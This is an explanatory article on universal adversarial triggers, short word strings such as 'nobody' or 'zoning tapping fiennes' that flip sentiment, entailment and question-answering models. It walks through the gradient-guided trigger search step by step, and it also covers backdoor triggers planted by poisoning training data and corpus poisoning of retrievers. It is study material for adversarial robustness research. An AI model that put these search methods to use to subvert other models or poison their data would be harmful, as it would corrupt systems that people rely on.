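# Universal adversarial triggers against sentiment, entailment and reading comprehension models

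## The three tasks and the models that were attacked

A universal adversarial trigger is a short string of words that pushes a language-processing model toward an output the attacker chooses, whatever text the attacker adds it to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) named these strings in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. In one experiment, they put the words "zoning tapping fiennes", which have nothing to do with the films, in front of favourable film reviews. A classifier that had judged most of those reviews correctly then labelled most of them unfavourable.

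Strings like this are a security problem because anyone can copy one and use it without knowing how the model works. They should also reveal something general about what the model has learned, since a string that succeeds on hundreds of unrelated texts can't depend on the particulars of any one text. Wallace and colleagues argued that some of their triggers worked because the models relied on accidental patterns in the training data. To judge that argument, readers need to know something about the data, the models, and how well the models did before the attacks.

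### Sentiment, entailment and reading comprehension

Sentiment classification labels the opinion in a sentence as positive or negative. The attacks used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, had three people rate every phrase of every sentence on a scale from very negative to very positive. The binary version drops the neutral sentences, which leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development (tuning and checking during the work) and 1,821 for the final test. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words won't solve the task, because "I liked every single minute of this film" is positive and "I didn't like a single minute of this film" is negative, although they share most of their words.

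Natural language inference, or entailment for short, takes two sentences. The first is the premise and the second the hypothesis, and the model has to pick one of three labels for the relation between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

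| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

The entailment dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. The three labels are therefore almost equally common, and a model that always gave the same one would be right about a third of the time.

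The contradiction label assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Without this assumption, a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic would be compatible, since there could be two boats. Even with it, people disagree about some pairs. Bowman and colleagues collected four extra judgements for about a tenth of the corpus, and an individual judgement matched the majority label 89.0% of the time. A model with an accuracy in the high eighties agrees with the majority about as often as a single annotator does.

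Reading comprehension here means finding the answer to a question in a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The model returns an answer span, which is a continuous stretch of the passage. For a passage in which precipitation "falls under gravity" and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the right span is "gravity". Every question has an answer in its passage, so a model for this dataset always returns a span. Anyone who can add a sentence to the passage can therefore add candidate answers.

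SQuAD answers are scored by exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a human annotator gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough", the answer fails on exact match. For F1, both returned words are right (precision 1) and they cover two of the four reference words left after removing "the" (recall 0.5), so the score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one annotator's answers with those of the others. Most of the mismatches arose, as in this example, because people chose different start or end points for the same answer.

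### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradient

A neural network calculates with numbers, so it first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, called the token's embedding.

Researchers usually take embeddings from a separate round of training on a large body of ordinary text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which trains simple networks to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, and keeps the resulting vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and some directions in the space correspond to relations between words. For example, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lies closest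 to the vector for "queen". *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced another method for the same purpose. Both methods produce a lookup table with one row per word, so "bank" gets the same row whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, leaving the rest of the model to distinguish the two meanings.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained a network on about 30 million sentences to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. To embed a word, ELMo runs the whole sentence through this network and takes a weighted sum of the network's internal layers at that word's position, with the weights tuned to the task. The vector for "bank" therefore depends on the rest of the sentence, so ELMo's embeddings are called contextual, while those of word2vec and GloVe are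 fixed. With fixed embeddings, an attacker has a finite list of vectors to try, one for each word in the vocabulary. ELMo has no such list for words, because a word's vector changes with its sentence, but it reads each word as a series of characters, and those have fixed vectors.

A classifier's output is a probability for each label. Training needs a single number for how bad that output is, and this number is the loss. All the models here use cross-entropy loss, which for an input with correct label $y$ is

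$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y).$$

The loss is about 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. For SQuAD, the model gives each position one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end, and the loss is $-\log p_{\text{start}} - \log p_{\text{end}}$ at the correct positions.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes: for each number that goes into the calculation, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. If $e$ is the embedding of some token and $\delta$ a small change to it, then

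$$\mathcal{L}(e + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + \delta^{\top} \nabla_{e}\mathcal{L},$$

where $\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient with respect to $e$. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and changes them a little at a time so that the loss on correct labels falls. An attacker can put the same calculus to another use by leaving the weights alone, writing the label they want in place of the correct one, and asking which change to the input would lower the loss.

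### The attacked models

Most of these models contain an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Learned gates control what enters the memory and what leaves it, so that a word early in a sentence can still affect the result at the end. A Bi-LSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left and joins their outputs at each word. The sentiment classifiers that Wallace and colleagues attacked were Bi-LSTMs, one with word2vec embeddings and one with ELMo. (The paper's appendix calls the first of these GloVe-based. Either way its embeddings are fixed.)

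The entailment attacks targeted two designs. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of them, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM). ESIM runs a Bi-LSTM over the premise and hypothesis, then matches each word of one sentence with a weighted mixture of the most similar words of the other, a step called soft alignment or attention. A second Bi-LSTM processes these comparisons, and a final layer picks the label.

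The Decomposable Attention model (DA) keeps the alignment but drops the LSTMs. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) reasoned that matching small pieces of the premise and hypothesis is often enough to judge entailment. If Bob cannot sleep because of the thunder, one can infer "Bob is awake" by pairing "cannot sleep" with "awake" and ignoring the rest. The model compares each word with its aligned counterpart, adds up the comparisons and classifies the sum. In its basic form, it ignores word order. Given a premise in which horses pull a carriage with a dog in it, it accepted the hypothesis that the horses ride in a carriage pulled by the dog. Because of this design, a word added to the hypothesis has the same effect at the front as at the end, and it adds its own term to the sum that decides the label.

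The main target for SQuAD was BiDAF (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016, *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*), which uses LSTMs and attention in both directions between passage and question. It returns the span with the highest product of start and end probability. QANet (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018, *QANet*) also outputs start and end probabilities, but instead of LSTMs it uses convolutions to handle nearby words and self-attention, in which each word draws directly on every other word of the text, to handle distant ones. Wallace and colleagues also tested a BiDAF with ELMo embeddings and one with an added component that builds word vectors from characters.

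Before any attack, they measured the following scores. Those for SQuAD are on the development set, because the test set is not public.

| Task | Model | Embeddings | Score without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Bi-LSTM | word2vec | 86.4% accuracy |
| SST | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | 89.6% accuracy |
| SNLI | ESIM | GloVe | 86.8% accuracy |
| SNLI | DA | GloVe | 84.7% accuracy |
| SNLI | DA | ELMo | 86.4% accuracy |
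| SQuAD | BiDAF | GloVe | 63.5% exact match, 74.6% F1 |
| SQuAD | QANet | not stated | 65.0% exact match, 75.8% F1 |
| SQuAD | BiDAF | ELMo | 71.6% exact match, 80.7% F1 |
| SQuAD | BiDAF | with characters | 68.4% exact match, 77.9% F1 |

Several of these scores are a little below those the models' inventors published. Chen and colleagues reported 88.0% for ESIM, and Parikh and colleagues 86.3% for DA. The basic BiDAF was deliberately simple, and its score is close to the 65.0% exact match that Seo and colleagues got when they removed the character-level part of their own model. The gap is larger for QANet. Yu and colleagues reached an F1 of 82.7% on the same development set, seven points above the version that Wallace and colleagues used. That version was barely better than the basic BiDAF, so its results show how triggers affect a different architecture, but rather little about how they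 affect a stronger one.

Performance also varied by label and question type. On SNLI, all three models did best on entailment pairs, at 89% to 91%, and worst on neutral ones, at 80% to 85%. On SQuAD, the basic BiDAF got an exact match on 80.6% of "when" questions, 72.5% of "who" questions and 60.0% of "where" questions, but only 32.3% of "why" questions. The development set has just 155 "why" questions, compared with 1,109 "who" questions.

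The entailment and reading comprehension models that Wallace and colleagues attacked in 2019 date from 2016 to 2018 and are tiny by present standards. DA had 382,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. BiDAF had about 2.6 million, and Seo and colleagues trained it in roughly 20 hours on one graphics card. ESIM was among the best models for sentence pairs until Google's BERT arrived in late 2018, according to *Using Prior Knowledge to Guide BERT's Attention in Semantic Textual Matching Tasks* (2021). Apart from the embeddings, each of these models learned only from the training set of a single task, so no other data would have corrected for a quirk in that set.

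### Attacks, access and shortcuts

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, such as a spam message reworded until it passes the filter. Most attacks are tailored to one input, so the attacker has to start again for the next.

The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Wallace and colleagues had white-box access to both sentiment classifiers, to ESIM and DA with GloVe, and to the basic BiDAF. They treated DA with ELMo, QANet and the other two versions of BiDAF as black boxes and tested them with triggers found on other models. A trigger transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was found on. Transfer matters to an attacker who can't see inside the target but can train a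 similar model. It also matters for explaining why triggers work, since models with different designs and the same training data may share a weakness because of the data.

A dataset artifact is a pattern left in a dataset by the way it was made, which predicts the label without the reasoning the dataset's makers wanted to test. A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that works on its dataset but is not how its designers meant it to solve the task.

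## What makes a trigger universal

Wallace and colleagues define a universal trigger as a token sequence that works on "any input from a dataset". The single token "nobody" is one example. In SNLI, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." Adding the trigger changes the hypothesis to "nobody There are animals outdoors." The same word can go in front of any other SNLI hypothesis. When Wallace and colleagues added it to the entailment pairs of the test set, the DA model labelled nearly all of them contradictions.

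A trigger can fail on some inputs and still count as universal. The term comes from image classification, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers showed in 2017 that one faint pattern of noise could change a classifier's output on most images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, define such a pattern as one that changes the output for most images and stays under a fixed size limit. Words can't be made faint, so attackers limit the trigger's length instead. Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice.

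### The objective

To attack a single text, the attacker needs trigger tokens that make the model give the target label for that text. A universal attack needs one trigger for the whole dataset, so the attacker minimises an average:

$$\arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(a;x))\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the "nobody" attack |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | one input text | a hypothesis, with its premise left as it was |
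| $D$ | the distribution of inputs | SNLI pairs whose correct label is entailment |
| $a$ | the trigger tokens | "nobody" |
| $a;x$ | the trigger joined to the input | "nobody There are animals outdoors." |
| $f$ | the model, with its weights frozen | ESIM and DA, used together |
| $\tilde{y}$ | the target label | contradiction |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | the loss | minus the logarithm of the probability of contradiction |

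Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or average, of the loss over inputs drawn from $D$, and $\arg\min$ selects the trigger with the lowest average loss. Nobody can average over every possible input, so Wallace and colleagues estimated the loss on batches of examples. For the classifiers, they searched for triggers on the development set and measured success on the test set, which they had not used to choose the trigger.

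The average loss is a proxy for the attack success rate, but the two can rank triggers differently. If one word gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 on nine hypotheses out of ten and 0.001 on the tenth, its average loss is about 0.79. If another gives 0.6 on eight hypotheses and 0.3 on two, its average loss is about 0.65. Minimising the loss therefore selects the second word, although it succeeds on eight hypotheses and the first succeeds on nine. Attackers still use the loss because it changes smoothly with the embeddings and so has a useful gradient, while a count of successes stays flat until some prediction flips.

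In practice, $D$ covers only part of a dataset. Wallace and colleagues ran a separate search for each correct label, and for SQuAD a separate search for each type of question. The restriction mattered little for "nobody", because they also found it when they searched over neutral pairs.

The formula also has no term for whether adding the trigger changes the correct label. An attacker could therefore lower the loss by turning a positive review into a negative one, for example by prepending "I hated this".

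### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, a 2019 paper for the signal-processing conference ICASSP, arrived at the same objective independently. They believed that they were the first to attack text classifiers this way, and Wallace and colleagues credit theirs as parallel work. They also wrote down an untargeted version, in which any wrong answer will do:

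$$\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(y,\, f(a;x))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of each input, and the attacker raises the loss on it instead of lowering the loss on a chosen wrong label. If a word made the model label half of the entailment pairs neutral and the other half contradictions, it would succeed on every pair as an untargeted trigger but on only half of them as a targeted one.

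Behjati and colleagues ran most of their untargeted attacks on AG News, a set of news articles divided equally among four categories (World, Business, Sports and Sci/Tech). They put the trigger words at the start of each article and attacked three classifiers: a plain LSTM that classified from its state after the last word, a mean-LSTM that averaged its outputs over all words, and a Bi-LSTM.

| Trigger words | Plain LSTM | Mean-LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
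|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 93% to 50% with one word, holds only for the plain LSTM with the word at the beginning of the article. With one word at the end, that model was still at 88.7%. But with three words at the beginning, all three models fell to close to 25%. Five random words lowered the score by only about five points.

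Accuracy levelled off at 25% because the triggers made the model label almost every article Sci/Tech, which was correct for a quarter of them. The untargeted search had in effect found a targeted trigger. This is probably to be expected from a fixed string, because to lower accuracy further it would have to make the model label business articles Sci/Tech and also mislabel the Sci/Tech articles.

Behjati and colleagues searched for triggers by taking a step along the gradient in embedding space and then moving to the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. Wallace and colleagues instead estimated how each word in the vocabulary would affect the loss. They also tried a similar step-and-project method and found that it converged more slowly. Their scope was wider too, since Behjati and colleagues attacked only LSTM classifiers, on AG News and a five-label version of SST, and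 did not test whether a trigger found on one model worked on another.

The researchers guessed that this happens because technical words rarely occur outside Sci/Tech articles. Their most effective single word was "abandonware", meaning software that its owner no longer supports. The word is decent evidence that an article is about technology, so the classifier is not obviously wrong to give it some weight, but it gives it too much. The word "nobody" is much weaker evidence that a sentence is a contradiction, since that should depend on the premise.

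### Universal over inputs or over models

A string can work on every input but against only one model. "Nobody" works across inputs and against more than one model, including the DA model with ELMo embeddings, which Wallace and colleagues did not use in their search for triggers.

Other attacks use different text for each input. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a BiDAF system correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean. To write each sentence, their program changed key words of the question so that the sentence could not answer it, inserted a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into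 a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that did answer the question.

In the AddOneSent variant, Jia and Liang picked one of the approved sentences at random without consulting any model. Every model was therefore tested on the same sentence, and BiDAF's F1 fell from 75.5% to 45.7%. But the sentence about Jeff Dean is useless on a passage about rainfall, so only the method for writing such sentences carries over from one input to the next.

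Their AddAny attack was specific to both the input and the model. It searched for ten words, grammatical or not, to add to one particular passage and question. BiDAF's F1 fell to 4.8% on word sequences tuned against BiDAF, but only to 57.1% on sequences tuned against another model, Match-LSTM.

### Attacks that resemble triggers

Some attacks rewrite the input instead of adding to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for replacement rules that keep the meaning but change the prediction. Replacing "movie" with "film" in "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" changed a sentiment classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The rule made 2% of previously correct predictions wrong, and most of their published rules did the same to between 1% and 4%.

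Wallace and colleagues distinguish their triggers from these rules by arguing that a rule applies only where its pattern occurs. This is true of a rule that needs the word "movie", but another rule changes "?" to "??", which works on practically any question. That rule is close to a one-character untargeted trigger. It made a question-answering model get 3% of its previously correct answers wrong. For example, the model's answer for the length of the Rhine changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". None of the rules has a target, because the person applying one can't choose which wrong answer the model gives.

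Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, added the same small vector $\delta$ to the embedding of every token instead of changing the words. They chose $\delta$ to raise the average loss while keeping the length of $\delta$ below a limit $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, BERT's accuracy on binary SST fell from 92.9% to 58.5%, compared with 93.1% for a random vector of the same length.

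An attacker can't type this perturbation into a review, because the shifted vectors don't belong to any words, and would have to change the vectors inside the model instead. Gao and Oates tried to turn the perturbation back into text by replacing one word per sentence with the word nearest to its shifted position, but then the change depends on the sentence. Some of their examples are also unconvincing. In one, from a task that asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and the model correctly changed its verdict to unacceptable.

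Triggers are most similar to phrases that people wrote by hand. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the development set of MultiNLI, an entailment dataset with texts from several genres. The added phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same. The model with the best normal score fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, and six models lost about 23 points on average. Even "and true is true" lowered the best model's score to 47.2%.

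These phrases are as independent of the input as "nobody" is, but Naik and colleagues started from an assumption about the models' weaknesses, and part of it turned out wrong. They had included "not" because models seemed to treat negation as a sign of contradiction, but the extra errors were mostly neutral labels. They attribute this to the added words reducing the overlap between the hypothesis and the premise. They also retrained a Bi-LSTM on examples with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy recovered to 68.9% on that phrase but was only 49.0% on "green is not red".

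Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, took a step toward searching for triggers. They measured how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer, then composed empty phrases from generic words with a large influence. Putting "in not many words" before each question cut the accuracy of a model that answers questions about images from 61.1% to 32.5%. The phrase "answer this", made of words with little influence, only cut it to 55.7%.

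The abstract of that paper gives a larger drop, to 19%, but this figure combines three phrases and counts a question as wrong if any of them makes the model fail. An attacker could only achieve it by knowing which phrase works on which question, and the attack would then no longer be universal. The best single phrase, "what is the answer to", lowered accuracy to 31.7%. Similarly, the accuracy of the paper's model for answering questions about tables fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with four phrases combined, but to 10.0% with the best single phrase.

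A backdoor trigger works like a universal trigger once the model is in use, but the attacker creates it before the model is trained. For example, an attacker could add a few thousand pairs to an entailment training set, each with the meaningless token "qzx" in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction". A model trained on this data may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "qzx" appears. The attacker can choose almost any string, but must be able to tamper with the training. Wallace and colleagues did not tamper with training, so they had to search for a string that already worked. If they are right that patterns in SNLI explain why "nobody" works as a trigger, then the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses accidentally created something like a backdoor.

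### Why universality is worth having

A universal trigger is practical because an attacker has to find it only once. Anyone can then reuse a trigger such as "nobody" without querying the model. AddAny, by contrast, could take thousands of queries for a single question, which is why Jia and Liang tested it on a sample of 1,000.

Reuse helps defenders too, because they can block a string they have seen. Many triggers are also ungrammatical enough to stand out. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) responded by generating triggers that read more like ordinary English phrases and were harder for automatic detectors and human judges to spot.

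A trigger is also useful because, unlike a distractor sentence made for one passage, it shows how the model responds to a word in general. For "nobody", the evidence is limited to the inputs tested, which in SNLI are sentences written about photo captions.

Showing that the response comes from a flaw in the dataset requires further evidence. Image classifiers also have universal perturbations, and Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation for them. The first is geometric. Many images lie near the model's decision boundaries in similar directions, so a single perturbation can move most of them across. The second is that the perturbation contains features of the target class, as when noise aimed at the label "sea lion" visibly resembles a sea lion. This second explanation is close to what Wallace and colleagues believe about "nobody", but the geometric one requires no odd pattern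 in the data. The vector that Gao and Oates found is also hard to explain by words alone, since it corresponds to no word that could have predicted a label in training. To attribute the effect of "nobody" to SNLI, one has to check whether the words that fool the models also predict the labels in that dataset.

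## How the trigger words are found

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word triggers. To compare them exactly, an attacker would have to run the model on a batch of texts once for each trigger. Wallace and colleagues instead used the model's gradient, which requires white-box access, to estimate which words were promising, and ran the model only on those.

### One round of the search

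Suppose the attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label positive reviews negative. The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with the trigger "the the the" and put it in front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
2. Run the classifier on the batch (a forward pass) and compute the loss for the label "negative".
3. Work backwards through the network (a backward pass) to get the gradient of this loss at each of the three trigger positions, averaged over the batch.
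4. For each position, use the average gradient to estimate how every word in the vocabulary would change the loss, and keep the *k* words with the lowest estimates.
5. Going from left to right, put each of the *k* words into its position, measure the loss with a real forward pass, and keep the best.
6. Repeat with the new trigger until it settles.

In this attack, the search settled on "zoning tapping fiennes".

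Averaging the gradients in step 3 makes the search universal. Suppose that three reviews give gradients of (−3, 0), (−1, 2) and (−2, 1) at the first trigger position. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers rather than two.) The mean, (−2, 1), is the gradient of the average loss, which the attacker wants to lower. With cross-entropy loss, a review's gradient shrinks toward zero as the probability of the target label approaches 1. Reviews that the current trigger already flips therefore contribute little to the mean, and the next words depend mostly on the reviews it hasn't flipped.

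### The formula and its origin in HotFlip

Let $e_i$ be the current embedding at trigger position $i$, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary. The most promising replacement is

$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}}\ (e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L},$$

where $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the average gradient over the batch. This is the linear approximation of the loss with $\delta = e' - e_i$, leaving out the current loss because it is the same for every candidate. The product of $e_i$ and the gradient is the same for every candidate too. *AutoPrompt* (2020), which adapted the search to write prompts for language models, drops that term and gets the same ranking.

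Scoring a word takes one dot product, so scoring the whole vocabulary takes little computation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used the same formula to attack translation models in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They pointed out that a single matrix multiplication scores every word at every position, and takes no more computation than the step in which the model computes its output scores.

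The idea comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used it to change single characters in news articles. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. To change character $a$ into $b$, one subtracts 1 in the place for $a$ and adds 1 in the place for $b$. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_a}.$$

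This is the same estimate as before, because a token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table. By the chain rule, the slope for $b$ is therefore $e_b^{\top}\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$, and subtracting the slope for $a$ gives $(e_b - e_a)^{\top}\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$.

HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character change in an article with one forward and one backward pass, whereas an exact comparison needs a forward pass for each change. In one example, the classifier put an article about Soweto in the World category with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier chose Sci/Tech with 95% confidence.

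HotFlip attacked one text at a time and raised the loss on the correct label. One drawback listed in *White-to-Black* (2019) is that the method learns nothing from one text that would help it attack the next. Wallace and colleagues removed this limitation by averaging over a batch of texts, and lowered the loss on a target label instead of raising it on the correct one.

A trigger adds words to a text instead of replacing them, so the search has much more freedom to choose words unrelated to the original ones. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to replace whole words in film reviews, they had to prevent changes such as "good" to "bad", which would change the correct answer. They allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and could then fool the classifier on just 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

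Researchers still use the estimate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose word replacements in a model's written reasoning, so that the text will harm another model trained on it without permission.

### One replacement worked by hand

In this example, the mean gradient from the three reviews is (−2, 1), and the current word's embedding is (0, 0). Candidate A's embedding is (1.0, 0.2), so its score is 1.0 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.8. Adding a candidate's score to the current loss of 2.5 gives its estimated loss. The table gives the scores of two more candidates, along with invented losses.

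| Candidate | Embedding | Score | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | −1.8 | 0.70 | 1.74 |
| B | (0.6, −0.4) | −1.6 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

A has the lowest, and so most promising, score, and an attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose it. But the forward passes show that B gives a lower loss. The estimate is accurate only if the loss keeps falling at the same rate however far the embedding moves. In this example the loss curves upward, exceeding the estimate by the square of the distance moved. The estimate is therefore further off for A, which is about 1.02 from the current word, than for B, which is only 0.72 away.

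Keeping the best two candidates and measuring the loss for both is enough to find B here. Testing C would waste a forward pass, since the gradient already shows that C lies in the wrong direction. If the loss curved more sharply, even B could be worse than the current word, and the attacker would do better to keep the current word for that round.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, but replacing a word usually means a large jump between embeddings. The trigger search does not restrict replacements to words with nearby embeddings. By contrast, Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word, mainly to preserve the meaning, but they noted that the approximation was also more likely to hold over such short distances.

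Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient's ranking of replacement words with the true ranking. They attacked dense retrievers, which find passages for a search query by comparing vectors, and looked for a 30-token passage that would be retrieved for as many queries as possible. The word with the best gradient score was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time. It therefore makes sense to use the gradient to shortlist words and forward passes to choose among them.

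An earlier test on translation supports the same conclusion. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) changed one character in every word of German sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and true increases in the loss. They concluded that the estimate was good enough for ranking changes.

Gradient scores are a less reliable guide in a recent language model. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, looked for short texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One method they tested was greedy coordinate gradient, a later relative of the trigger search. It picks a position at random, samples replacements from the tokens with the best gradient scores and tests them with forward passes. Among the replacements that helped, high-ranked ones were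 hardly more common than lower-ranked ones, although a disproportionate share of the total gain came from the top ranks. The scores were also consistently too low for some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

None of these measurements comes from the classifiers that Wallace and colleagues attacked. They report that re-scoring greatly improved their own results, and show this on a sentiment classifier with a five-word trigger by varying the number of candidates they tested at each position.

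### Several positions and beam search

The effect of each word in a trigger depends on the other words. The gradient at the third position is computed while the first two words are still "the the", but the search may have replaced both by the time it reaches the third position. The list of candidates for that position is then somewhat out of date. Measuring the loss of the whole trigger and repeating the round with fresh gradients both help correct for this.

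A harder problem is that the best word at one position may lead to a worse trigger overall. Suppose that at the first position word P gives a loss of 1.9 and word Q gives 2.0. A search that keeps only the best option drops Q. But if the best second word lowers the loss to 1.2 after P and to 0.8 after Q, the search misses the better pair.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several triggers at once. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidate words per position, the attacker tries 20 triggers at the first position and keeps the five with the lowest loss. Trying 20 words at the second position of each gives 100 triggers, and the attacker again keeps the best five. With a beam size of 1, a three-word trigger takes 60 loss measurements per round. Without the gradient to select candidates, trying every word in a 20,000-word vocabulary at each of the three positions would take 60,000.

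HotFlip also used beam search, but ranked sequences of changes by adding up their gradient estimates. In their work on translation, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou got better results by adding the estimate for the next change to the true loss up to that point. Wallace and colleagues measured the true loss of every shortlisted candidate. This takes more forward passes, but an error in the estimate then matters only if it keeps a good word off the shortlist.

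Beam search made a large difference in the attacks on SQuAD and little or none in those on the classifiers. This is probably because a SQuAD trigger needs several words working together to make one particular span look like the answer, while each word in a classifier trigger can shift the prediction toward the target label more or less on its own. This explanation fits the work on translation, where Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou reserved beam search for their hardest attacks, which tried to replace one chosen word of the translation with another.

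Beam search may also slightly improve attacks on classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search of Wallace and colleagues on SST film reviews, with sentiment words allowed. The classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91.0% to 8.6% with the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless", and to 13.1% in a version without beam search. On negative reviews, accuracy fell to 9.3% with beam search and 15.9% without it. These differences are small compared with the overall drop.

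The choice of position also matters. Some later attacks use all of a round's forward passes on one randomly chosen position, and may pick it again after finding no improvement there. Su and colleagues instead spread the same 150 candidates over all 30 positions of their passage, five at each. Against one retriever, this raised the success rate by 15 and 17 percentage points on two sets of questions. The trigger search avoids the problem by visiting every position in turn.

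### Stepping through embedding space

Projected gradient descent is a slower alternative that Wallace and colleagues tried. It treats a trigger word's embedding like the pixels of an image and moves it a small step against the gradient, to $e_i - \alpha\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The new point almost never belongs to a word, so the attacker then moves to the nearest word embedding. Behjati and colleagues used a closely related method.

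The worked example shows one way it can stall. With a step size of 0.1, the embedding moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, −0.1). The word doesn't change, because the current one is still the nearest, at a distance of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for B and 0.85 for A. With a step size of 0.3, the embedding moves to (0.6, −0.3), and B becomes the nearest word. The outcome depends on how far apart the words are, whereas the linear estimate compares all of them directly and needs no step size.

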